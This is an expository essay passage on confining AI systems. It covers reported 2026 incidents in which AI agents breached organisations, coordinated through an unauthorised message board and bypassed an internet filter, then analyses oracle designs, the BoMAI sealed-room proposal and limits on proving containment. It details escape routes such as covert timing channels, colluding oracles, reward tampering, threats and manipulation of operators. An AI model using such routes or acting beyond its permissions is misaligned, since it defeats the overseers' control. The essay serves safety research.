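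On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during security tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), reported that the tests were misconfigured and that harmful code from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. By 9 September the company had disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026). A misconfigured test is weak evidence of how well sound confinement would hold. But misconfiguration can make several layers of confinement fail together, which makes it unreliable to multiply their separate failure probabilities. Several such cases at one company suggest that this kind of shared failure isn't rare.

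During the July test at OpenAI that led to the attack on Hugging Face, isolation failed because the agents reached both a real company and each other. METR's August report says that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their unauthorised board. In Lampson's terms, the board was a storage channel, since one agent could write there and another could read it later. Whatever one agent learned could then help the rest, so OpenAI could no longer treat the agents' boxes, about 1,200 in all, as independent.

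The first public warning came from Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were probably responsible. Babcock and colleagues warned that testing a system with human-level intelligence or more might itself be unsafe, but these agents did not need to match people at everything to cause harm during a test.

An incident on 20 September is a clearer example of a barrier failing in use. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports OpenAI's own account that an agent in a training run got past a filter restricting its internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. Such a filter is light containment, so its failure doesn't show that stricter containment would have failed too.

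The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used simulated targets, so it could measure how often a model exceeded its instructions without harming a real company. On 28 September it reported on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested without the software that normally blocks dangerous requests. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, without being asked to. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. These figures don't apply directly to the public version of Astra.

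None of these models was a superintelligence, so the failures are evidence against Turchin's hope that a box could hold a human-level system. They don't refute it, because Turchin had in mind dozens of independent measures, far more than a misconfigured test or a network filter provides. A list of failures also can't show how often boxes fail, since that depends on how many tests stayed within their limits too. But the incidents show that a system whose best skill is breaking into computers can defeat an ordinary box well before it can do everything a person can.

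## Limiting an AI to answering questions

The agents in these incidents could run commands on a computer. The medicine company could take that ability away, so that its system only answers the chemists' questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, call such a system an oracle and judge that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. A bad plan from an oracle remains text until somebody carries it out, whereas a bad plan from an AI that can act leads to harm unless somebody stops it. Karnofsky's tools also leave the decision to the user.

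But an oracle can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. It could pretend to be benevolent, offer bribes, make threats, or give useful advice whose side effects lead to its release. If the chemists asked how to speed up their research, the medicine system might recommend moving it to a faster computer outside the closed room. It might also ask for ten times as many chips, which really could help it answer a hard question more reliably. After several such reasonable requests, the company would own a far more powerful system. And if the chemists come to rely on its answers and stop checking them, the system will in effect be making their decisions. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites the 2012 paper for the view that isolating an oracle offers little guarantee of safety if its goals conflict with its users'.

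*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a worst case in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle is perfectly confined except for its answers, at least one possible answer would get it released, and release would bring it more reward than anything else. An ordinary oracle would then give the answer that frees it. The paper proposes one design that prevents the oracle from giving that answer and another that ensures it gains nothing by doing so.

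### Choosing from a fixed list

The low-bandwidth oracle has to pick its answer from a list its designers believe is safe. In the extreme case, it can only answer yes or no.

An AI's choice among n options carries log₂(n) bits of information, so a yes or no carries one bit and a choice among 1,024 molecules carries 10. Very few harmful messages fit into 10 bits. But a thousand such answers carry 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, which is enough for a persuasive letter of about 200 words or a short computer program. The AI's operator therefore has to limit the total number of bits as well as the bits in each answer.

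If the list is too long to check, designers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Nobody knows this length, and it depends on what people do with the answer. If the company has promised to give patients whichever molecule the oracle picks, and one molecule on the list is poisonous, a 10-bit answer can kill them. A hostile oracle can always choose the worst option, so every option must be acceptable to the company. The oracle can also send information through the timing of its answers, which is one of Lampson's covert channels. If an observer could distinguish 1,024 different delays, each answer would carry another 10 bits. The company could prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

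The oracle earns its reward after people have acted on the answer and seen the result. For the question of which share on a list will perform best over the next week, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest

R = (n − r)/(n − 1),

where n is the number of shares and r is the rank of the one the oracle chose. With five shares, the best earns a reward of 1, the second-best 0.75 and the worst 0.

This example also shows that an oracle's answer can change the outcome it predicts, which is a weakness of the design. Investors may buy the share because the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. For example, it is better to ask which of several molecules binds most strongly to a protein than which will reach patients first, because the company would probably fund whichever molecule the oracle named.

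Sometimes nobody can tell afterwards whether an answer was right. For example, if the company funds the research project the oracle recommends, it never learns how the others would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a randomly chosen project and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. People can compare the two projects by whatever standard they like, including one they never wrote down. *Contest*, a 2019 forum post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, applies this method to a choice among a million projects, which the oracle can answer in only about 20 bits.

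### Answers that earn a reward only if nobody reads them

The counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length. Its safety depends on when it receives a reward:

1. The company asks about something it can measure later, such as the share of hospitals that will adopt a new drug this year. Call this F.
2. The oracle gives its answer, o.
3. Usually, the company gives the oracle a reward of 0 and shuts it down, and only then does anyone read the answer.
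4. Occasionally, at random, the company hides the answer from everyone for good. This is an erasure. An automated system waits until F is known, compares it with o and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o).

I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which means the oracle gets the highest expected score by giving its honest estimate of F. One such rule is S = 1 − (F − o)².

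Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of erasure. If nobody reads a forecast, either 20 or 60 per cent of hospitals will adopt the drug, with equal probability, so the honest forecast is 40 per cent. Publishing that forecast would not affect adoption. But a forecast of 90 per cent would create so much excitement that exactly 90 per cent of hospitals would adopt the drug.

| Answer | Expected reward if people always read it | Expected reward with a 1% chance of erasure |
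|---|---|---|
| 40% (honest) | 0.96 | 0.01 × 0.96 = 0.0096 |
| 90% (makes itself true) | 1.00 | 0.01 × 0.71 = 0.0071 |

Unlike an oracle whose answers people always read, the counterfactual oracle gets more reward by being honest than by manipulating the hospitals. It gets no reward in the 99 per cent of cases where its forecast could influence someone, and in the remaining 1 per cent the forecast influences nobody. For the same reason, it gains nothing from an answer that would persuade the chemists to release it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches this conclusion using a diagram of causes and effects in which nothing that happens in the actual world affects the oracle's reward.

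Changing the chance of erasure multiplies both rewards by the same factor, so in theory even a tiny chance would be enough. But the oracle learns only from erased answers, so if it needs 1,000 scored answers to become accurate and the company erases 1 per cent, the company has to ask roughly 100,000 questions. *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* describes the arrangement more simply, as separate episodes for training, in which nobody sees the output, and for use, in which people read it but the oracle does not learn.

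### Forecasts for a world without the forecast

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so its prediction can be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this error with a small neural network that learned to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Without a published forecast, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people saw the forecast, a company earned 70 per cent of its original profit plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. For example, if a company would have earned 6 and the oracle predicted 6, publishing the forecast raised its profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

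The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. This confirms that the method teaches the intended kind of forecast. But this network couldn't have manipulated anyone, so the result isn't evidence that the method would restrain a system that could.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a forecast that ignores the effect of its own publication is of little use to someone who wants to act on it. The obvious alternative is a forecast that remains true after publication, which for the company above would be 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. But there may be several such forecasts. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. If the oracle tells her and her investors 10 per cent, they lose heart and 10 per cent becomes correct. If it tells them 90 per cent, they work harder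 and invest more, and 90 per cent becomes correct. By choosing which forecast to give, the oracle changes the start-up's chance of success, and a capable system could learn to use that choice for its own ends.

Heitzig would have the oracle report a range, calculated by a fixed rule that leaves it nothing to choose. In simple cases, one end of the range is what would happen without a forecast. The other is the value reached by publishing a forecast, correcting it for people's reaction, and repeating this until it stops changing. For the imaginary company, the range is 6 to 10.5. The founder would learn less from a range than from a single number, but the oracle would have less power over her.

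People who want a warning want a forecast that ignores its own effect. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope the prediction will prove false because they acted on it. If the medicine company asks how many patients a side effect will harm, it wants to know what will happen if it does nothing. But when the answer is erased, the company has to go without the warning. The paper also proposes a version in which the erasures happen only in the world model the oracle uses for planning.

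### What the designs take for granted

The counterfactual oracle needs questions whose answers can be scored later by a machine that the oracle can't corrupt. A numerical answer is easy to compare with the true value. For a long report, the company needs software that judges how closely the report resembles the correct one, and the oracle might write text that exploits a flaw in that software. The oracle might also learn to maximize its recorded score instead of its accuracy, as Cohen's agent learned to maximize whatever number its camera captured.

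Both designs also require each run to be an episode, a bounded interaction after which the reward can't change, and the oracle must care about nothing beyond that episode. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Several oracles could do the same, so both designs also assume that oracles don't work together. Suppose the company considers any message of up to 5 bits safe but has 1,024 molecules to choose from, which takes 10 bits. It asks one oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5. If it can't check and reward the first answer before running the second oracle, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message, and both gain if the message frees them.

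Counterfactual oracles can be dangerous when one oracle's answer is hidden while people read another's. If a company erases one oracle's answer and asks a second oracle the same question instead, the first will predict a world that the second has influenced. Two companies that erase answers at different times would have the same problem, and their oracles could learn from each other's influence.

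In a scheme based on a suggestion in the comments on *Contest*, the company promises that, if an answer is erased, its staff will observe events for a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle is asked to predict that message. If a hostile AI would take over during that week and write the message itself, an accurate oracle would predict the AI's message, and the staff would read it before the takeover happened. If the staff could also consult oracles during that week, a chain of messages could reach back from much further in the future. One commenter proposes not using week-ahead oracles for a week after any erasure. That would break the chain, but a hostile message could still come back one week.

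The most doubtful assumption is that training produces an oracle with the intended goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke treat the oracle as maximising its reward for the current episode, and *Contest* also describes this as part of the design. A system that secretly had another goal, such as making later questions easier, would not be deterred by receiving no reward for answers that people read. With a 1 per cent chance of erasure, 99 in 100 of its manipulative answers would reach readers. A short list of permitted answers would still restrict that system, because it limits what the system can send, whatever its goal. The low-bandwidth oracle is therefore the better choice when people distrust the training, even though it can express much less.

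### Which questions fit

| Question for the medicine system | Low-bandwidth oracle | Counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,024 known molecules binds best to this protein? | Suitable, since a laboratory can test the answer | Suitable, if the company still runs the tests after an erasure |
| How many people will catch malaria next year? | Possible with a list of ranges, but people may act on the answer | Suitable, because it predicts what happens without the warning |
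| Will the company's share price rise? | Unsuitable, because the answer may move the price | Accurate only for a market that hasn't seen the answer |
| What would a completely new kind of drug look like? | Unsuitable, because nobody can list the options | Possible only indirectly |

The last row matters most to the company, because it wants new drugs. An indirect way to get them is to ask the oracle what people would have produced. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020) judged that the best ideas for counterfactual oracles were of this kind. The company could commit to having its chemists spend a year working on a malaria drug if an erasure happens, and ask the oracle to predict their final report. If it asked 100 such questions, each with a 1 per cent chance of erasure, its chemists would do the work once on average, and the company would get the other 99 reports almost immediately. But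 the reports would contain only what the chemists could have discovered themselves. The oracle would also have to be accurate already, because one scored report per 100 questions is far too little to learn from.

In another contest entry, the oracle predicts what a committee would recommend doing next, and a machine automatically carries out the predicted recommendation. The oracle and the machine together are an agent, even though the oracle only answers questions.

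### Language models that use tools

A language model that only chats resembles an oracle, but developers usually train it partly on people's ratings of its answers, so it is rewarded for its effect on a reader. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that this can give a model goals its designers never specified. They add that a model trained to imitate human writing may also imitate human drives, such as self-preservation.

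Many models also act before they answer. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) describes systems that return a response like any oracle, but may first make plans, change files and use online services. If the medicine system spent three hours running code on the internet to produce a one-word answer, limiting the answer to one word would not prevent the code from doing harm. The company would have to limit every command too, but a coding agent restricted to 10 bits per task could hardly write a line of code.

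The low-bandwidth idea is more practical when one AI checks another. A reviewer that can only allow or block each of an agent's actions sends one bit per decision, or 125 bytes over 1,000 decisions, so it would have great difficulty persuading anyone of anything. But it can still do harm by allowing a dangerous action, so the company has to trust its judgement.

Bengio and colleagues propose a reviewer of this kind, called Scientist AI. Its central predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true. Like the counterfactual oracle, the predictor is never rewarded for the effects of its answers. It learns from a fixed dataset that separates observations from claims, so "this drug is safe" in an advertisement is recorded as something the manufacturer wrote. The design is meant to keep preferences from developing, whereas earlier oracle proposals were meant for containing a finished superintelligence.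 This makes Scientist AI closer to motivation selection than to confinement.

In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates the consequences, and other software allows the patch only if the risks are below set limits.

Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

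R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data equally well, before training favours any of them. C is the factor by which training could increase that share. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000 (both invented numbers), the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because causing a serious disaster would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. These arguments are plausible, but they are not measurements, and the step that labels the data so far exists only as a list of requirements. The result also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, interactions between several predictors, or the safety of any agent built around the predictor.

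Companies are likely to build such agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that a very capable system need not be an agent, but describes strong economic pressure to reduce human oversight. An oracle was originally thought safer because a person would decide what to do with each answer, and no person does if software carries out whatever the predictor allows. If each action is allowed up to a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, 30,000 agents taking 1,000 actions a day each could cause up to 30 serious harms a day on average, even if every prediction were accurate.

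## A formal design that seals the human in with the AI

A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so people can't talk with it and reward it for being helpful. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a system that people could talk with and reward for being helpful, as long as the person giving the rewards stays locked in a room with it until the rewards are final. They call it Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), where "myopic" means that it maximises reward only within the current episode. Most proposals that combine a box with a human are informal, but Cohen and colleagues define their algorithm mathematically and prove theorems about how capable and safe it would become.

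### An episode in the sealed room

Suppose the medicine company runs its system as BoMAI. The computer is in a room with one door, and a chemist acts as the operator, the person who gives the rewards. An episode goes as follows:

1. The operator enters and starts the episode, and the door locks.
2. The system prints a message of limited length on a screen.
3. The operator types a reply, also of limited length, and a reward between 0 and 1.
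4. The exchange continues for a fixed number of steps, within a time limit.
5. The door opens only after the episode is over. If the operator presses the exit button early, the system first receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

The system learns from earlier episodes, but it chooses each message only for the reward it can still earn before the door opens.

Cohen and colleagues write that having a human in the loop is "not a safety measure". The operator is there because no program can judge some tasks, such as whether a research plan is promising. If software could score the answers, the company could leave the room empty without changing the argument for safety.

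That argument depends on the room's walls. In Cohen and colleagues' plan, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded, from the inside out, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, a second concrete box, and a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The computer is set into the inner concrete wall, where she can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. She types by blocking laser beams, and blocks another beam to end the episode. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the equipment erases the computer's memory and dynamite destroys the room. Cohen and colleagues think her job would still be much safer than a coal miner's.

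The hardest part to seal is the support that holds up the glass box, because the operator could tap out a message that travels through it as vibration. Cohen and colleagues propose cancelling most of the vibration and masking the rest with random noise, but they leave the detailed engineering unsolved. They think a large company or a country could afford the room.

### Why power outside the room earns nothing

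The argument that BoMAI would not seek power in the outside world has four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, which ends the episode.
3. By then, the operator has already given all the rewards for that episode.
4. Changing the outside world therefore can't help BoMAI earn more reward in the current episode.

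Suppose an episode has 20 steps, and the medicine system can earn 0.8 at each step by being helpful, for a total of 16. It could instead spend four steps persuading the operator to leave and install a program that would give it full reward in the next 1,000 episodes, but it would then earn at most 4 in the current episode. An agent that maximized its reward over all 1,001 episodes would compare 4 + 20,000 with 16 + 16,000 and choose persuasion. BoMAI stays helpful because it counts only the current episode's reward, where helping earns 16 and persuasion earns at most 4.

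The design needs both the box and the myopia. A boxed agent that cared about later episodes could get the operator to carry out its plan after she left. If a myopic agent had a network connection, it could interfere with its reward before the episode ended. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently trying to find out how their test's scorer worked, and an agent that cared only about that one test could have the same reason.

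### A mentor the system needs less and less

The operator gives the rewards. A second human, the mentor, sometimes takes over and chooses the system's messages.

BoMAI needs the mentor because it has to learn what happens when it does something new, but it shouldn't explore alone. The forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019) explains that an agent with unlimited curiosity would have to try killing everyone, just to check that this wasn't "a weird cheat code". The mentor therefore explores for BoMAI, one whole episode at a time.

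Before each episode, BoMAI calculates how much it expects to learn from letting the mentor take over, both about the world and about how he behaves. It hands him the episode with probability

p = min(1, η × IG).

IG is the expected information gain, which measures how far the system expects its beliefs to move, and η is a constant the designers choose. Suppose the system considers two theories equally likely, and watching the mentor would settle which is right. The expected gain is then 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), so if η is 0.5, the system calls the mentor with a probability of about 35 per cent. Once it is 99 per cent sure of one theory, the expected gain falls to 0.056 and the probability to about 3 per cent.

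Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these probabilities, added up over all future episodes, have a finite expected sum:

E[p₀² + p₁² + p₂² + …] < ∞.

The proof relies on the system starting with a finite amount of uncertainty, which limits the total it can expect to learn. In each episode, it can expect to learn at least p, the probability of calling the mentor, multiplied by how much he would teach it. Since p is itself proportional to how much he would teach it, this product is proportional to p². The sum of p² over all episodes must therefore be finite.

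If the expected sum were 5, for example, the expected number of episodes in which p was 10 per cent or more would be at most 500, because each would add at least 0.01. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the system ever stops calling the mentor. If p were 1 in the first episode, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, the squares would add up to only about 1.64. The system would still call the mentor, on average, about 14 times in the first million episodes and 21 times in the first billion, and the expected number of calls would keep growing without limit.

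Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, give an explicit upper limit for the sum:

η × Ent(w) / (w(πʰ) × w(μ)).

Ent(w) is the system's initial uncertainty. The two terms in the denominator are the probabilities it initially assigns to the correct description of the mentor's behaviour, πʰ, and of the world, μ. With a vast number of possible descriptions, these probabilities could be tiny. If their product were 10⁻³⁰ and the numerator were 100, the limit would be 10³². The sum might be far smaller in practice, but a company could not get a useful estimate from the theorem of how long it would need the mentor.

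A second theorem concerns ability. Let Vᴮ be the reward BoMAI can expect in episode i, and Vʰ the reward the mentor could expect in its place. Then, with probability 1,

lim inf (as i → ∞) of (Vᴮ − Vʰ) ≥ 0.

For any margin, however small, there is an episode after which BoMAI never falls short of the mentor by more than that margin. This is because its predictions become accurate for both its own plans and the mentor's behaviour, and it chooses the plan it predicts will earn the most reward. Both theorems assume that the correct descriptions of the world and the mentor are among those BoMAI considers from the start.

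Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence because it applies to any task that the operator can reward. They expect BoMAI to become much better than its mentor, because people learn only a small part of what they could from their observations. This is a guess, and the theorem guarantees only as much reward as the mentor would earn. If the mentor is bad at designing medicines, BoMAI could be too.

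Once the company is satisfied with the results, it can dismiss the mentor, though it then loses the guarantee of further improvement. BoMAI's dependence on him is factual, because he supplies something it lacks, but the dependence disappears as BoMAI learns. This doesn't undermine the argument for safety, which never relied on BoMAI needing him.

### Rewards that someone could change later

Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in their four-step argument. The operator's rewards are final when she types them, but the computer stores them in memory, and someone could change that memory after the door opens.

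BoMAI plans with a world-model, a hypothesis that predicts which replies and rewards will follow its messages. It picks the most probable one at the start of each episode. Its reward could be modeled as the number the operator types or as the number stored in the computer's memory. Like the box and the camera in Cohen's later thought experiment, these two world-models fit past experience equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. A system that used the second could try to trick the operator into starting some process outside that would later change the stored rewards to 1. It would then have a reason to influence the outside world even though it was maximizing only the current episode's reward.

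Cohen and colleagues try to make the second world-model less probable from the start. Each world-model is a simple computer program that works in two phases. During an episode, it has a limited amount of memory, ℓ, in which to work out the replies and rewards. Between episodes it can use as much memory as it likes. The initial probability of each program contains the factor

β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1.

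A program that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode can wait until the episode ends to calculate anything about that world. A program in which the reward depends on later outside events has to calculate those events before it can output the reward, so it should need more memory. If β is 0.5 and the second program needs ten more memory cells, its starting probability is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times lower.

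The safety proof assumes that this difference in memory always exists. Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events that the system's actions in that episode have caused. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that any world-model that predicts accurately enough but isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. If so, they can prove that

P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign world-model) → 1 as β → 0.

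Designers could make eventual safety as probable as they like by choosing a small enough β, but a very small β would slow learning. Suppose β is 0.001 and an accurate model of the room and the operator needs a terabyte more memory than a crude model that guesses at random. Each extra memory cell makes the accurate model 1,000 times less probable at the start, which takes about 10 bits of evidence to offset. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² cells, so the system would need about 8 × 10¹³ bits of evidence. Even if each episode supplied a million bits, that would take 80 million episodes.

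Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence for their assumption in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simple tasks such as balancing a pole. They compared the size of ten tasks with the memory used by programs that performed better than the median. The size of a task was how many numbers describe its state, and the width of a neural network's widest layer stood in for memory. For each task, they took the smallest network that did well enough:

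| Numbers describing the task's state | Width of the network's widest layer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 |
| 8 | 64 and 128 (two tasks) |
| 11 | 64 and 110 (two tasks) |
| 24 | 400 and 1,600 (two tasks) |

Larger tasks generally went with wider networks, though the second-smallest task used a narrower one than the smallest. This is weak support for the assumption, because the programmers chose the widths, possibly without trying to save memory, and the tasks differ in more than size. The assumption is about modelling a room alone versus modelling the same room with part of the outside world. Cohen and colleagues suggest testing pairs of tasks in which one contains the other, but they had found no data for this and don't claim to have settled the matter.

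### Safe eventually

Even if the assumption is true, the theorem proves only that BoMAI becomes safe at some point, not when, and a single disaster before then could defeat the purpose of the design. In the comments on the forum post, which discuss an earlier version of the design, one reader pointed out that the safety result allows the system to cause trouble any finite number of times. Another asked how long it would take to become safe, and Cohen replied that he hadn't yet thought about this very carefully.

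Cohen suspects that BoMAI would be safe throughout its life. The published paper's informal reason is that the system would soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens early, which people could easily teach it during the episodes the mentor controls. It would learn this long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

That is plausible for a system that knows little about computers. But both world-models predict a reward of 0 after an early exit, so the system can't learn from this lesson that tampering with the memory would be useless. Once it knows enough to think of tampering, its safety depends mainly on the memory penalty.

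### Pressure on the operator

The operator is the system's only source of reward, so the system has a strong incentive to influence her. The computer engineer Wei Dai asked Cohen whether BoMAI would manipulate the operator's mind to get the maximum reward if it could, and Cohen said yes. Even without manipulating her mind, the system gets the most reward by giving answers that convince her, and these need to be correct only to the extent that she can tell whether they are.

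The operator's freedom to leave can also make the system worse at its task. In Dai's example, the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether she needs emergency treatment. If she does and the system tells her so, she will leave and it will earn no reward for the remaining steps, so it tells her she is fine. Dai suggested letting the operator give a single reward for the whole episode at any time, so that the system would have less reason to keep her in the room.

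BoMAI could also threaten to damage the outside world unless the operator rewards it. Since it doesn't care what happens there, it would have no reason to prevent the damage even after she gave in. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this extremely dangerous, because the damage could happen only through something the operator did after leaving, and she could do nothing. However, she would have to know which actions to avoid. If BoMAI had hidden the danger in its design for a medicine, doing nothing would mean giving up the medicine.

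Dai thought it more than 90 per cent likely that, with long enough episodes and answers, the best way to earn reward would be something like hypnotising the operator or persuading them to adopt a world view in which the AI deserves high rewards. Cohen expected manipulation to be harder than most tasks. He proposed dividing the room in two, with a second operator who watches the first and can only end the episode.

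Another commenter argued that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator, and that it was safe because manipulation gave it an easy source of reward. If the operator could resist manipulation, the system might seek reward in other ways, such as interfering with the electrical circuits. Cohen disagreed and said the system is safe because it has no goals outside the room, but he accepted that this holds only if the box is secure. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone could build a room that a superintelligence couldn't escape, as the theorems assume.

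### After the door opens

The operator eventually leaves and acts on what she has read. BoMAI has no incentive to make her do harm outside, but it has no incentive to prevent harm either. If she gives a high reward for a molecule that poisons patients a year later, the poisoning does not reduce BoMAI's reward.

Dai's main worry was that the operator might leave the room with a harmful but very persuasive idea and spread it. This would be a side effect, since the system needed her to believe the idea only while she was in the room. Cohen replied that such a surprising outcome is unlikely unless something is trying to bring it about. This is a good reason to think any one episode would probably not end in a catastrophe, but the company would run many episodes.

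When the system gives bad answers, Cohen suggests that people keep trying. A cancer researcher could ask for a proposal, test it outside the room, and, if it fails, return with a better understanding of why. In the next episode, she could ask the system for the best argument against its new proposal. Cohen and colleagues think this is acceptable because deception inside the room isn't catastrophic, so people can adjust the setup until it works.

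Dai objected that repeated adjustments give a catastrophic kind of manipulation more chances to occur. He added that the argument against a proposal may itself be misleading, so the researcher would need to hear a reply to that argument too. If every argument had three plausible replies, there would be 59,049 chains of ten replies to check, far too many to cover in separate episodes.

### Two variants of the design

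In 2021, Cohen and colleagues proposed two variants meant to produce answers that are correct, not merely convincing. The first puts two AIs in the room to argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. The operator decides who wins, and both lose if the door opens early. A false argument should be harder to defend when an equally capable opponent is looking for its flaws. Dai doubted that this would protect the operator from manipulation. One side could claim that the other was about to take over her mind, and she couldn't check without reading more from the other side.

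The second variant replaces the operator's reward with a test of what she has learned. At the end of the episode, the operator reads about a possible event and states how likely she thinks it is. The system's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happens. If she says 90 per cent, the score is −0.11 if the event occurs and −2.30 if it doesn't. If she says 50 per cent, the score is −0.69 either way. The system therefore does best by making her beliefs accurate.

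This would work even for events that happen outside after the operator leaves, because the system predicts their outcomes with a method that doesn't treat them as depending on its own actions. It therefore has no incentive to change those outcomes to improve its score. It still needs the box, because otherwise it might gain power and replace the operator with something better at predicting.

The scoring also has problems. In the forum post, Cohen describes an early version that might tell the operator to predict that every proposed treatment will fail, because most do. It might also respond to a question about curing cancer with a lesson in economics, if that would improve her predictions more.

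### From a definition to a working system

Nobody can build BoMAI exactly as Cohen and colleagues define it, because it would have to simulate the whole world, along with many alternative worlds, and compare every possible sequence of messages. Even a 300-bit message, about 37 characters of ordinary text, has roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible versions. Cohen and colleagues compare their design to minimax, a theoretical method for playing games perfectly that came before practical programs such as AlphaZero.

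Developers have already used one part of the design, learning from human behaviour. According to the 2021 paper, the first expert-level programs for Go and the video game *StarCraft* used human guidance when exploring. But these programs are evidence only that a mentor can help a system learn, because they had no operator to manipulate and no reason to seek power outside the game.

A practical version would also face competition. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that people who got only convincing answers would fall behind others whose AI advisers had more freedom. The company would have to accept this disadvantage, pay for the room, and lock its operator in for every conversation.

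The myopia might not carry over to a practical system either. BoMAI is myopic by definition, because its formula for choosing actions counts no reward after the current episode. A neural network trained in separate episodes has no such formula, and might develop longer-term goals that happened to earn high rewards during training. Cohen accepted that developers would need to check whether any practical approximation made the system unsafe. They would have to do this before relying on the room, because a network with goals for later episodes could behave perfectly until the operator carried its plan outside.

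## Whether containment can be proved

The theorems about BoMAI assume that the room is sealed. A company that relied on a room or a lock would also want proof that it works. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, argues that no general proof is possible for a superintelligence, because nobody can write a perfect test for harmful programs.

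### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts to ten, and others run for ever, such as one that keeps adding 1. It can be hard to tell which kind a program is. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Every even number anyone has tried is such a sum (8 = 3 + 5, for example), but nobody has proved that they all are, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop.

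The halting problem is to find one procedure that determines in a finite time, for any program and input, whether the program would stop. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no such procedure exists. A common version of the proof starts from the assumption that somebody has written one, called Halt. A second program, Contrary, reads the text of a program and uses Halt to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary then runs for ever if Halt returns yes and stops if Halt returns no.

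When Contrary is given its own text, it runs for ever if Halt predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halt predicts that it will run for ever. Halt is wrong either way, so it can't exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable when no program can answer every case of it correctly.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues start from a favourable case, in which people have already defined harm exactly. They then look for a procedure, Harm(R, D), that determines whether program R would harm people given input D, which can be as complex as the state of the world. A controller would let R run if Harm returned "no" and block it otherwise.

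To show that Harm can't exist, they define a program called HaltHarm, which takes another program T and an input I:

1. It runs T on I.
2. It then does something that harms people.

The first step is harmless because T only calculates. If T never stops, HaltHarm never reaches the second step, so it harms people only if T stops. A perfect Harm could therefore determine whether T stops on I by checking whether HaltHarm is harmful. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

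Suppose someone tells the medicine system to search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and to release a poison if it finds one. The company couldn't know whether this instruction would ever hurt anybody without answering a question that mathematicians have been unable to answer since 1742.

To extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence could simulate any other program and could take at least one harmful action. They cite Rice's theorem, which extends undecidability to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. They conclude that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence had arrived.

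### What the theorem leaves open

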